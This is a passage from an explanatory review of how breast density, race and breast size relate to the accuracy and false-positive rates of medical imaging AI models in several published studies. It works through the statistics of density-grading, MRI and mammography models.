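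*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of chest X-rays, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tested 117 models at each of two hospitals. Like the Duke forests, each model was a simple classifier that worked from features computed beforehand. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant racial difference in false positives, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. Using a single decision threshold for everyone thus produced unequal errors even where AUC was similar. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold in each group before retraining a model. At Duke, this would mean publishing the full range of sensitivities and specificities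 by race.

Normal tissue also seems to contribute little to recognising tumour types. Saha and colleagues tested features one at a time, and all but four of those that predicted a subtype better than chance came from the tumour alone. Two of the four came from FGT, and two combined tumour and FGT. FGT is therefore less likely to have a large effect on the predictions, although it could still alter the tumour features by affecting how well the software outlines a tumour.

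### Measuring the effect of tissue

Huti and colleagues did not report percent density, FGT volume or breast size by race. The studies they cite for racial differences in density measured women having mammograms in Philadelphia and St. Louis, not cancer patients at Duke. Women scanned with MRI can differ from other women. In Philadelphia, for example, Black and White MRI patients had nearly the same amount of FGT. So Huti and colleagues' study doesn't establish that the two groups at Duke differed in breast tissue.

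Much of the missing information exists. Duke University includes breast density from mammogram reports in the clinical data, and the 529 features include breast and FGT volume. The collection does not include height, weight or BMI. Chen and colleagues measured density in the healthy breast of 890 of these patients, but reported it by age, not by race. Given their standard deviation of 9.6 points, a comparison of about 200 Black and 625 White patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 points. The difference in Philadelphia was about 2.9 points. Researchers could also repeat the measurement with the networks that Lew and colleagues trained on Duke scans.

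If density did differ, the next step would be to vary density and race separately. Researchers could split the patients of each race into those with denser and less dense breasts, then train one forest on each of the four groups, with the same number of patients and the same mix of tumour types, ages, tumour sizes and scanners in each. All four forests would then score the same new patients.

If density causes the errors, a forest trained on White women with fatty breasts should do worse in White women with dense breasts, a difference race can't explain. It should also do about equally well in Black and White women of similar density. If a racial gap remains between women of similar density, something else must contribute, such as breast size, scanner settings or differences between tumours. Comparing performance by density is practical, since *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a competition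 for breast MRI models that uses some of the Duke scans, already scores fairness by density, age and menopausal status.

When patients can't be matched, resampling can partly substitute. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) resamples test patients so that each racial group has the same age distribution and disease frequency. At Duke, researchers could draw Black and White test groups that each have 60% Luminal A tumours and see how much of the gap disappears. However, this would reuse the same 102 Black women without adding new patients.

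The main obstacle is sample size. Detecting a six-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 990 test patients from each group. The Duke collection has 203 Black patients, and dividing them by density and tumour type would leave only a few dozen in most subgroups. A study of this design would therefore have to combine scans from several hospitals, with density measured the same way at each.

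## AI that grades density, tested across racial groups

The Duke forests predicted tumour type, so normal tissue could affect them only indirectly. Other models predict the density grade. If such a model grades density too low in one racial group, women in that group may receive the wrong notification letter, and a risk calculator that uses density will underestimate their risk.

### Agreement and uncertainty in a 33-site trial

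In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) tested a density-grading network on images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which compared digital with film mammography. The collection has 108,230 mammograms from 21,729 patients at 33 sites, read by 92 radiologists. The team tested the network on about 36% of the images, all from patients not included in the training data.

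They measured agreement with the radiologists by weighted kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With linear weights, a miss by one grade counts as two thirds of an agreement, a miss by two grades as one third, and a miss by three as none. This is the same as

κ = 1 − (average distance between the two grades) ÷ (average distance expected by chance).

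With the trial's mix of densities, the model and the radiologist would differ by an average of about 0.82 grades by chance alone. The overall kappa of 0.646 therefore means they differed by an average of about 0.29 grades. If they never differed by more than one grade, they agreed for about 71% of women.

The team also measured epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited training rather than from an ambiguous image. They graded each image 100 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. If the grades vary a lot, the network has not learned a stable rule for that kind of image. One measure of uncertainty is the variance of the 100 predictions, and a simpler one is 1 minus the probability of the most likely grade.

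| Group | Share of data | Kappa | Variance (× 1,000) | 1 − top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 ± 0.015 | 3.5 | 0.287 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 ± 0.019 | 3.9 | 0.292 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 ± 0.020 | 4.3 | 0.285 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 ± 0.042 | 3.5 | 0.296 |
| Other race | 0.7% | 0.625 ± 0.031 | 3.7 | 0.286 |
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 ± 0.021 | 3.4 | 0.280 |
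| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 ± 0.011 | 3.7 | 0.304 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 ± 0.024 | 3.2 | 0.272 |
| Other scanner | 2.5% | 0.551 ± 0.025 | 5.9 | 0.270 |

Agreement was almost the same for Black and White women, and clearly lower only for Hispanic women. The ± figures show how much kappa varied between five training runs, not between different samples of women. The test set probably had about 290 Hispanic and 140 Asian women, which gives margins of error of roughly 0.06 and 0.09. The gap of 0.074 for Hispanic women is therefore only just larger than chance would explain.

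Kappa also depends on the mix of densities in each group. If a model misgraded 29% of women by one grade in every group, its kappa would be 0.66 for White women, 0.64 for Hispanic and Asian women, and 0.61 for Black women, given the density mixes in the BCSC registries. Density mix could therefore account for about 0.02 of the gap in kappa between White and Hispanic women.

The gap between scanner types was larger, at 0.107. Lu and colleagues reported results by race and by scanner separately, so some of the gap for Hispanic women could come from the machines or radiologists at the sites they attended.

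They found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race. The network's confidence, measured by its top probability, was slightly higher for Hispanic women than for White women, and highest for images from the rarest scanners, which it graded worst. The variance was highest for Hispanic women and for images from the rarest scanners, so it gave a better warning than the top probability did.

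A hospital might send the most uncertain cases to a radiologist, which can improve average performance without helping every group equally. When the team excluded the most uncertain 25% of cases, kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682. But the average difference in kappa between two racial groups was larger than when they excluded only 1%. It rose from 0.041 to 0.059 when they chose the cases by top probability, and from 0.037 to 0.047 when they chose by variance. Choosing by variance also reduced the difference between scanners from 0.061 to 0.040.

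### Accuracy by race in newer models

Three later studies report the share of examinations or images for which a model chose the radiologist's exact grade.

| Test | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, trained on Black women only | 82.5% | 81.6% | 82.6% | – |
| Emory, trained on White women only | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.7% | – |
| Emory, trained on both | 83.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | – |
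| Boston | 73.6% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| St. Louis, digital mammograms | 71.8% | 71.9% | – | – |
| St. Louis, synthetic mammograms | 70.8% | 72.3% | – | – |

The Emory figures come from Khara and colleagues, who also predicted race from the same images. Leaving Black women out of training lowered accuracy in Black women by at most 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. None of the three models was trained on images of Asian women, yet all three graded Asian women about as accurately as the others, even though 73% of the Asian women's examinations were dense, against 41% of the Black women's. This is good evidence that a difference in density between groups need not harm a model trained on plenty of examples of every grade. All the machines came from one manufacturer and 13 radiologists had read over 90% of the examinations, so other hospitals may have less consistent images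 and labels.

*Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* (Anant, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) compared three network designs in St. Louis. None had a consistent racial gap. The table shows one of them, ResNet-50. On digital mammograms, it correctly classified 90.8% of White women's images and 92.0% of Black women's as dense or non-dense, the decision that determines the notification letter. The digital test set had equal numbers of all four density grades. In ordinary screening, more women are in grades B and C, on either side of the boundary between non-dense and dense, so more letters would differ from the radiologist's.

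The Boston result is less reassuring. Dorfner, Dorster and colleagues (2025), in *DBT-DINO*, trained a model on tomosynthesis images and tested its density grades on 94,536 examinations. The figure for Asian women was 4 points lower than the figure for White women. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error would be about 3 points even if each of the 1,058 Asian women counted only once. The researchers saw no systematic bias, and noted that density itself differed between the groups.

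The density mix probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. The model was better at categories A and D than at B and C, but most women in every BCSC group are in B or C. If density alone caused the 4-point gap, and the groups had the BCSC mixes, accuracy would have to be about 35 points lower in C than in B. That is unlikely given the model's 79% accuracy on a test set balanced across the four grades. Publishing the accuracy for each grade and race as numbers would show how much of the gap density doesn't explain.

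### Moving a model to another population

A model that is equally accurate across racial groups at one hospital may not work at another. *Toward explainable AI approaches for breast imaging* (Cavalcante, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BiomedCLIP, a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to a narrower task. BiomedCLIP was first trained on 15 million pairs of images and text from medical articles. The team adapted it with mammograms from the University of Pennsylvania, training it to place each image close to a written description of its density grade and far from the descriptions of the other three grades. The model assigns a new image the grade whose description is closest.

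The study used 19,000 of 96,995 images, selected so that the common density grades would not swamp the rarer ones. Black women had 47% to 49% of the examinations and White women had 46% to 47%. Accuracy was 74% with digital, synthetic and tomosynthesis images together, and 73% for a separate model trained only on synthetic images.

The team then tested the combined model, without retraining, on 29,470 images from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) collection and 22,937 from Emory. The AUC for telling one grade from the other three was between 0.80 and 0.93, so the model ranks women well at hospitals outside its training data. AUC doesn't measure whether the boundaries between grades are in the right place, though. If the model gave every woman at a new hospital a somewhat higher probability of dense breasts, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more women would be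 told they have dense breasts.

Cavalcante and colleagues report no results by race. The Emory test mainly tests the effect of a change in hospital and equipment. It is a weak test of a change in racial mix, because about half the women in the Emory data that Khara and colleagues used were Black, similar to the share in the Pennsylvania data.

A study of ultrasound involved a bigger change in racial mix. Ultrasound is cheaper and more portable than mammography. In *Deep Learning Predicts Mammographic Breast Density in Clinical Breast Ultrasound Images*, Bunnell, Valdez and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a woman's mammographic density grade from her ultrasound images. They used 302,574 images from 10,393 women in Hawaii, where about 60% of the population is Asian. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Models for BI-RADS Breast Density Prediction*, Chen, Bunnell and colleagues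 (2026) tested three of these networks on 2,000 examinations in New York, 68% of them from White women. The table gives the AUCs for the network with the best overall result.

| Density category | Hawaii | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.841 | 0.814 |
| B | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| C | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| D | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| All, pooled | 0.854 | 0.885 |

Performance by grade hardly changed, but the pooled figure rose, probably because it partly depends on how well a model's predictions reflect how common each grade is. Category C made up 58% of the New York examinations but 46% of the Hawaiian test set.

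Heterogeneously dense breasts were the hardest to recognise in both Hawaii and New York, where the three networks had AUCs of 0.699 to 0.729. The weakness already existed in Hawaii, so the new racial mix can't be the cause. A middle grade is harder to separate because it can be confused with the grade on either side. In the BCSC, half of Asian women but only a third of Black women have heterogeneously dense breasts (category C), so a model that is equally weak at this grade in every group would affect a larger share of Asian women.

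The New York study does not report performance by race, and its 179 African American, 80 Asian and 38 Hispanic patients were too few to measure it precisely. It shows that the networks still worked in a different population, but equal performance across racial groups within one population would be stronger evidence that they work across races.

The team also put the predicted density into a ten-year cancer risk model. The AUC was 0.541, compared with 0.570 using the mammogram grade, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.23). In Hawaii, Bunnell and colleagues had found almost no difference for five-year risk, with AUCs of 0.633 and 0.637. But age alone gave an AUC of 0.628, so density added very little in that comparison, and even large errors in density would have been hard to detect.

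### When the reference grade is biased

All these studies use the radiologist's grade as the correct answer, but radiologists don't always agree with themselves. In the study by van der Waal and colleagues, three radiologists graded some of the same examinations twice and repeated their own grade only 63% to 85% of the time. A model that matches 75% of radiologists' grades may therefore be close to the highest agreement possible.

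Random disagreement in radiologists' grades lowers a model's measured accuracy, but a systematic error in those grades may not. For example, radiologists graded fewer Black women than White women as dense among the Philadelphia MRI patients, even though the two groups had similar FGT volumes. A model that reproduced all those grades would score 100% in both groups and keep the 20-point difference between them.

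A less accurate model would repeat the error too. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 women, 40 have a large volume of dense tissue. Radiologists grade 36 of the 40 as dense in the group with smaller breasts, but only 24 of the 40 in the group with larger breasts. A model that agrees with the radiologists 90% of the time in both groups, whatever the grade, would grade 82% of these women as dense in the first group but only 58% in the second.

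Whether the grade is wrong depends on what it is used for. The volume of dense tissue may predict cancer risk better, but the proportion of dense tissue may matter more for judging whether a tumour could be hidden, since a large fatty breast has more places where a tumour would stand out.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) used Emory mammograms to test how wrong labels affect models that sort breasts into two density classes. The researchers deliberately mislabelled density in one subgroup. When that subgroup was the majority and its images came from a recognisable make of scanner, its true positive rate was 0.898 if the validation set, normally used to tune a model, had correct labels, but 0.518 if the validation labels were biased too. A smaller set of reliable validation labels may therefore prevent much of the damage from poor training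 labels.

Without such a set, comparing a model with its own labels can hide the problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studied models that outline structures, warns that once a model has learned biased labels, its disagreement with those labels underestimates severe bias. Jones and colleagues argue more generally that an evaluation has no reliable ground truth if label quality may differ between groups. To test a density model, researchers could measure FGT on MRI in a sample of women from each group and check whether the model gives the same grade to women with the same volume or proportion of FGT.

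### Giving a set of grades

Conformal prediction makes a model's doubt visible by replacing a single grade with a set of possible grades. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, applied it to the DMIST images. To get sets that contain the radiologist's grade 95% of the time, the method works as follows:

1. Train a model that gives each grade a probability.
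2. For each image in a separate calibration set, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the radiologist's grade.
3. Find the value q that about 95% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new image, output every grade with a probability above 1 − q.

If q is 0.90, the set includes every grade with a probability above 0.10. A woman whose probabilities for grades A to D are 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.08 would get the set {B, C}. That set doesn't determine whether her letter should say that her breasts are dense.

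The 95% is an average over all women, so coverage could be 96% in a large group and 85% in a small one. Calibrating by group means finding a separate q for each group, which brings each to 95%. The model doesn't get better at grading, so the sets become larger where it is weaker. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) found this trade-off with photographs of 114 skin conditions in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*. At a 90% target, calibrating by skin type reduced the average difference in coverage from 0.026 to 0.024, but increased the difference in set size from 3.5 to 9.7 conditions.

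On the DMIST mammograms, group-calibrated sets were larger for Hispanic women, women over 50, women with large breasts and one type of scanner. The result for Hispanic women agrees with their lower kappa in the earlier study, but both results come from the same trial, so this is not independent confirmation.

Large sets can be of little use. A set of all four grades always contains the right one but gives the radiologist no information. When the team discarded such sets, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.72, but this removed 56% of the predictions.

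The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration patients. On 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, coverage fell further below its target than in the trial data, even though the sets were larger. Small groups are another problem. A tenth of the trial's patients would include about 39 Asian women, and with one score per woman, the second-highest score would set the threshold for all Asian women.

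Equal coverage may not lead to equal decisions either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets with 600 people who classified photographs, biographies or recordings of speech, a quarter of them without sets. In all three tasks, group-calibrated sets produced a more unequal benefit across groups than ordinary sets did, because people gained most from small sets and the groups that were harder to classify got larger ones. The team recommends equalising set size instead. None of the tasks was medical, so radiologists might respond differently.

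Neither approach corrects bias in the radiologists' grades used as the reference. When coverage is measured, a set counts as correct if it contains the radiologist's grade. If radiologists grade one group too low, a set that contains only the low grade therefore still counts as correct. To correct that error, a hospital would have to calibrate the sets against a better measurement of the tissue.

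## False alarms at Emory and Duke

A false alarm brings a woman back to the clinic for more images and sometimes a biopsy. For every 1,000 women screened in the United States, radiologists call back about 100 and order biopsies for 30 to 40 of them to find 5 cancers, according to figures cited in *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography* (Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, 2023). In the British data from Payne and colleagues, false positives were nearly twice as common in density category D as in category A. If dense tissue affects AI models in the same way, Black women should on average have fewer false alarms than White women, and Asian women should have more.

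### Patches of tissue at Emory

Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell normal from abnormal patches of mammograms. They used the Emory collection, from which Khara and colleagues had predicted race. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the same study, with confidence intervals.

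The abnormal patches were areas that a radiologist had marked on a screening mammogram before calling the woman back. The normal patches came from other parts of those mammograms and from mammograms that a radiologist had cleared. According to Woo and colleagues, the team paired each marked mammogram with a cleared one of similar brightness and cut a patch of the same shape from the same place. This made it harder for the network to tell normal from abnormal patches by position or overall brightness.

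The test set had 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients, none of whom were in the training data. The network had an AUC of 0.975 and recognised 92.7% of the abnormal patches. Only 118 of the 6,142 abnormal patches were proven cancers, so the network mostly learned what makes radiologists call a woman back. A false positive in this study is a patch that the network flagged but no radiologist had marked.

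Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy, sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged patches that are abnormal) for each race within each density category. These three figures are enough to estimate the share of normal patches that the network flagged.

| Density category | All women | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| B | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| C | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
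| D | 15.1% | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| All categories | 7.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

False positives were more than three times as common in density category D as in category A. They were equally common in Black and White women overall, although the rate was slightly higher for Black women in every category. This can happen if more of the Black women's patches came from less dense breasts, where false positives are rarer. The figures for category D are the least certain because they come from only 256 normal patches across all races.

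### How the regression separates race from density

To compare women of different races with similar breast density, the team fitted a logistic regression to the 7,248 normal patches. It works like the BCSC regression for dense breasts, but predicts whether the network flags a patch from race, age and density category.

The reference patch comes from a White woman under 50 with almost entirely fatty breasts, and all its terms are zero. Raising e to the power of a term gives an odds ratio, and the odds ratios multiply. For a patch from a Black woman in her fifties with heterogeneously dense breasts, the odds of a false positive are 1.107 × 0.914 × 2.406 ≈ 2.4 times those of the reference patch. Nearly all of that increase comes from density.

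| Compared with the reference group | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Published risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category B | 1.33 | 0.98 to 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Category C | 2.41 | 1.80 to 3.22 | 1.89 |
| Category D | 3.86 | 2.49 to 5.99 | 2.49 |
| Black women | 1.11 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Women of other races | 0.98 | 0.75 to 1.28 | 0.99 |

Density categories C and D had significantly more false positives than category A, but neither race nor age had a significant effect. The result for Black women doesn't rule out an effect of race, because the interval includes odds up to 34% higher. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression, as described, treats every patch as independent even though many patients contributed more than one.

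The published risk ratios appear to be too close to 1. The usual conversion from an odds ratio is

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio),

where p₀ is the false-positive rate in the reference group. For density, that rate is about 4.5%, but the published figures fit a p₀ of 19%, which is the share of correctly cleared patches that came from category A. Using 4.5% gives risk ratios of 1.31 for B, 2.26 for C and 3.42 for D, close to the ratios between the raw rates.

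The same mistake is clearer in the results for missed abnormalities. The network missed 19% of architectural distortions, where tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, and about 6% of other abnormalities, yet the published risk ratio is only 1.037. The odds ratio is 2.575.

Zhang and colleagues report that nearly all subgroups differed before adjustment and that most of these differences disappeared after it. Confounding may explain the change, but so may the statistical test, which the team also changed. For the unadjusted comparisons, they resampled the test patches 200 times and ran a t-test on the 200 results from each group. This treats the resamples as new data, so even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough resamples. For example, the false-positive rate was about 8.3% in women of other races and 7.5% in White women. The t-test gave P < 0.001 for this difference,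 while an ordinary comparison of the two rates gives a P value of about 0.4.

The team found that missed abnormalities did not vary significantly with density or between Black and White women. The density estimates are hard to interpret because the published confidence interval for category B (0.421 to 1.049) does not contain its odds ratio (1.132). Women of other races had somewhat fewer missed abnormalities than White women (odds ratio 0.75, P = 0.050).

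### Dense tissue or the choice of patches

The link between density and false positives could come from the tissue itself, because overlapping FGT can resemble an abnormality. But it could also come from how often dense patches were abnormal in the training data.

In the test set, 19% of the patches from category A were abnormal, compared with 47% in B, 51% in C and 56% in D. Woo and colleagues say they matched normal patches to abnormal ones on density, but the matching must have been loose. If the training patches had a similar pattern, a network could improve its accuracy by classifying patches as abnormal more often when the tissue was dense. It would then produce more false positives in dense breasts even if their normal tissue were no harder to recognise.

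The proportions of abnormal patches were much closer between the two races, at 46% for Black women and 43% for White women. Race would therefore have done little to help the network tell abnormal patches from normal ones, even though other networks can recognise race in Emory mammograms. The team could find out how much of the density effect comes from the tissue by retraining the network with equal numbers of normal and abnormal patches in every density category.

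### Splitting a gap into density mix and remainder

A difference in density between groups can produce a gap in false positives, hide one or reverse it. To separate its contribution, let s be the share of a group's women in a density category and f the false-positive rate in that category. Then, adding over the four categories,

Black rate − White rate = Σ (s for Black women − s for White women) × f for White women + Σ s for Black women × (f for Black women − f for White women).

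The first sum is the effect of density mix, which is how much White women's overall false-positive rate would change if they had Black women's densities but kept their own rate in each density category. The second sum is the rest of the gap, which comes from differences in the false-positive rate between Black and White women in the same density category.

The Emory study does not give density by race for its normal patches, but the distributions that Moore and colleagues found in St. Louis can stand in for it. With the Emory false-positive rates, they give

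White women: 0.103 × 4.3% + 0.527 × 5.2% + 0.319 × 9.7% + 0.050 × 15.3% ≈ 7.0%

Black women's densities with White women's rates: 0.173 × 4.3% + 0.578 × 5.2% + 0.220 × 9.7% + 0.029 × 15.3% ≈ 6.3%

Black women's densities with Black women's rates: ≈ 7.1%.

Density mix therefore lowers the Black women's rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and the remainder raises it by about 0.8. The two almost cancel, so the groups look alike if you compare only their overall rates of 7.0% and 7.1%. The remainder could still be chance, since race had no significant effect in the regression.

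A similar calculation with the adjusted risk ratios gives the effect of density mix without relying on separate rates for each race. Using the published ratios, and setting category A to 1,

White women: 0.103 × 1 + 0.527 × 1.249 + 0.319 × 1.891 + 0.050 × 2.486 ≈ 1.49

Black women: 0.173 × 1 + 0.578 × 1.249 + 0.220 × 1.891 + 0.029 × 2.486 ≈ 1.38.

Differences in breast density alone would then give Black women about 7% fewer false positives than White women, or about 9% fewer with the recalculated risk ratios. With those recalculated ratios and the density distributions from the BCSC registries, Black women would have 7% fewer false positives than White women, and Asian women would have 17% more.

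In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) used a related method to compare how often heat maps of the areas that influenced a classifier pointed to the cancer in dense and other breasts. With one type of map, the peak fell on the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of other breasts. Adjusting for the kind of lesion, its size and other factors cut the gap from 14 to about 8 percentage points. But Jaheen notes that density may itself affect which lesions radiologists find, so adjusting for lesion type could remove part of a real density effect.

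Even if denser breasts explain why a model causes more false alarms in Asian women, those women still get more unnecessary tests.

### More false alarms from a whole-image model

A second model trained on Emory mammograms gave a less even result, although its AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used 217,672 whole images from 20,128 patients. The model had to separate images that radiologists had graded as suspicious, highly suspicious or proven cancer from those graded as normal or benign. Its overall AUC was 0.945.

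The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that were truly positive, was significantly lower in Black patients. The table gives approximate values calculated from the published specificity, accuracy and share of positive images.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 68% |
| False positives per 1,000 negative images | 1.8 | 3.9 |
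| Positive predictive value | 92% | 87% |

The predictive values understate the difference in false positives. Negative images from Black patients were more than twice as likely to cause a false alarm as those from White patients. Positive images were also more common among Black patients, which should have raised their predictive value. It would have been about 94% if their false-positive rate had matched that of White patients.

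Differences in breast density can't explain this gap, because they should have produced a small gap in the opposite direction. In this model too, false positives rose with density, from 1.2 per 1,000 negative images in category A to 5.1 in category D. At these rates, Black women would have about 8% fewer false positives than White women, given the St. Louis density distributions.

The odds that an image was positive were about 1.3 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, which may have contributed to the false alarms. A model that recognised race could therefore have improved its accuracy by giving Black patients higher scores. Kundu and colleagues did not test whether the model used race this way.

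The mix of screening and diagnostic mammograms is another possible explanation. Radiologists normally grade a screening mammogram 0 if it needs follow-up, and the team left out images with that grade. Most positive images must therefore have come from diagnostic examinations, while many negative ones came from screening. A model could learn to flag features of diagnostic images, such as close-up views. If more of the Black patients had diagnostic images that turned out to be normal, they would then have more false positives. Comparing the groups on screening images alone would test this.

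Scanner type is a weaker explanation. The team notes that most of the Black patients' images came from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions, but so did 88% of all images.

The model also missed a larger share of positive images in Black patients with almost entirely fatty breasts (category A), where its sensitivity was 62%, compared with 68% overall. Dense tissue hiding tumours would not explain this, since fatty breasts should be the easiest to read. Across all patients, sensitivity and the false-positive rate were both lower in category A than in category D, the densest. A model that gives lower scores to fatty breasts would produce both results. Only 558 positive images came from category A across all races, so the 62% has a margin of error of at least 4 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

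Kundu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested another developer's model on the RSNA collection, where the label was cancer itself. Sensitivity fell from 50% in density category A to 42% in category D. The collection does not record race. The effect of density on missed cases thus varies with the data and with what the model was trained to predict, so a correction that works for one model may make another worse.

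### A commercial system at Duke

In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial, FDA-approved system on tomosynthesis screening examinations from 4,855 women at Duke: 1,316 White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic. None of the women was diagnosed with breast cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that can raise the risk of cancer) in the following two years, so the researchers counted every alarm as false.

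The system gave each examination a case score for the certainty that cancer was present and a risk score for the chance of cancer within a year. The researchers used the vendor's thresholds to decide which scores counted as positive, then used regression to relate false positives to race and ethnicity, age, and breast density.

False-positive case scores were more likely in Black women than in White women (odds ratio 1.5, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.8) and less likely in Asian women (0.7, 0.5 to 0.9). At these ratios, if the system flagged 10% of White women, it would flag about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women who were otherwise similar.

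Both differences are the opposite of what density mix would predict. The regression adjusts for density, so the odds ratios leave out the effect of density mix. If density affected this system as it affected the Emory patch classifier, including that effect would narrow both gaps. Black women's total rate would be about 1.43 × 0.91 ≈ 1.3 times White women's, and Asian women's would be about 0.72 × 1.17 ≈ 0.84 times White women's.

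This combination is only an illustration, because the studies differ in the model, the hospital and the kind of image. They also differ in whether they count false alarms by patch or by examination. An examination covers many patches, and each can raise a false alarm, so a relative difference in patch rates becomes smaller when researchers count examinations. Suppose an examination consists of ten independent patches and one false positive is enough to flag it. Patch rates of 7.0% and 6.3%, a relative difference of 10%, then give examination rates of 52% and 48%, a relative difference of about 7%.

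The odds ratio for Black women was 1.5 at Duke and 1.11 in the Emory patch study. The confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is only just larger than chance would explain, so the results may be less contradictory than they look.

At Duke, women with extremely dense breasts had 2.8 times the odds of a false-positive risk score compared with women with fatty breasts (1.3 to 5.8). But density is a risk factor for cancer, and a woman can be at high risk without developing cancer within a year. A high risk score in a woman who stays cancer-free is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a high case score.

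### What could explain the Duke result

One possible explanation is a shortage of Black women in the training data. In RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), Nguyen says that few demographically diverse databases exist for training and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. But a shortage alone does not explain why Asian women, who may also have been scarce in the data, had fewer false alarms than White women while Black women had more. Kundu and colleagues say the Duke findings are hard to interpret without details of the training data.

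The system might instead give higher scores to Black women and lower scores to Asian women, whether or not they have cancer. With a single threshold, it would then produce more false alarms in Black women but also find more of their cancers, and do the reverse in Asian women. In a comparison that Strand presented in 2025, AI models gave Asian women with cancer lower scores than Swedish women, which would fit this explanation for Asian women. The Duke sample contained no cancers, so it can't show whether sensitivity differed. Adding women with cancer from each group would show whether the system is worse at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it in one group or only needs a different threshold.

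Breast size is another possible explanation. A larger breast contains more tissue that a system could wrongly mark, and adjusting for density category doesn't adjust for size. In the Philadelphia MRI study, Black women's breasts had about 1.5 times the volume of White women's. In New Zealand, Asian women's breasts had about 0.65 times the volume of Pākehā women's. If the breasts had the same shape, their areas would differ by factors of about 1.3 and 0.75. If false alarms were also proportional to area, they would be about 30% more common in Black women and 25% less common in Asian women than in White women, close to what the Duke odds ratios imply.

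This explanation would also fit the small and uncertain effect of race in the Emory patch study, since cutting out patches removes most information about breast size. It would not fully explain why the whole-image model at Emory had a rate more than twice as high in Black patients. None of these studies tested breast size. Researchers could test it by adding breast area to the regression and checking whether the odds ratios move towards 1.

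Calcified arteries could account for some false alarms. They were the only finding the system marked in the mammogram from this study described earlier. It gave them a score of 90, which led to a case score of 96 for the whole examination. If we again assume that the system flagged 10% of White women, such marks would have to cause false alarms in about 4 more of every 100 Black women than White women to explain the full difference. Radiologists could check this by recording what the system marked in each flagged examination.

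At Duke, age strongly affected the odds of a false-positive case score. Compared with women aged 51 to 60, the odds were 1.9 times as high at ages 71 to 80 and 0.6 times as high at ages 41 to 50. Calcified arteries could explain this, since they become more common with age, but density cannot, because breasts tend to become less dense. The regression included age, so a simple age difference between the racial groups should not explain the gap between them. In the Emory patch study, by contrast, age had no significant effect on false positives.

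### Density and a commercial system in Norway

A study by Marthe Larsen and colleagues, published in *European Radiology* in August 2026, shows that density can strongly affect Transpara, a current commercial system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that the team ran version 2.1 on 200,000 examinations from eight Norwegian breast centres, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic machines. The women had 1,235 cancers found at screening and 368 interval cancers.

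The system also measured density by volume. According to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026), the researchers set the four density groups in advance to contain 15%, 40%, 40% and 5% of examinations. From the least dense group to the densest, the AUC for finding cancer fell from 0.955 to 0.857, and interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 examinations.

Among cancers found at screening, however, the AUC did not differ significantly between density groups, so the fall depended largely on interval cancers. The combined AUC is an average of the AUCs for the two kinds of cancer, weighted by the number of each. If interval cancers are harder to detect and make up a larger share of cancers in dense breasts, the combined AUC will fall as density rises, even if the system detects each kind equally well at every density.

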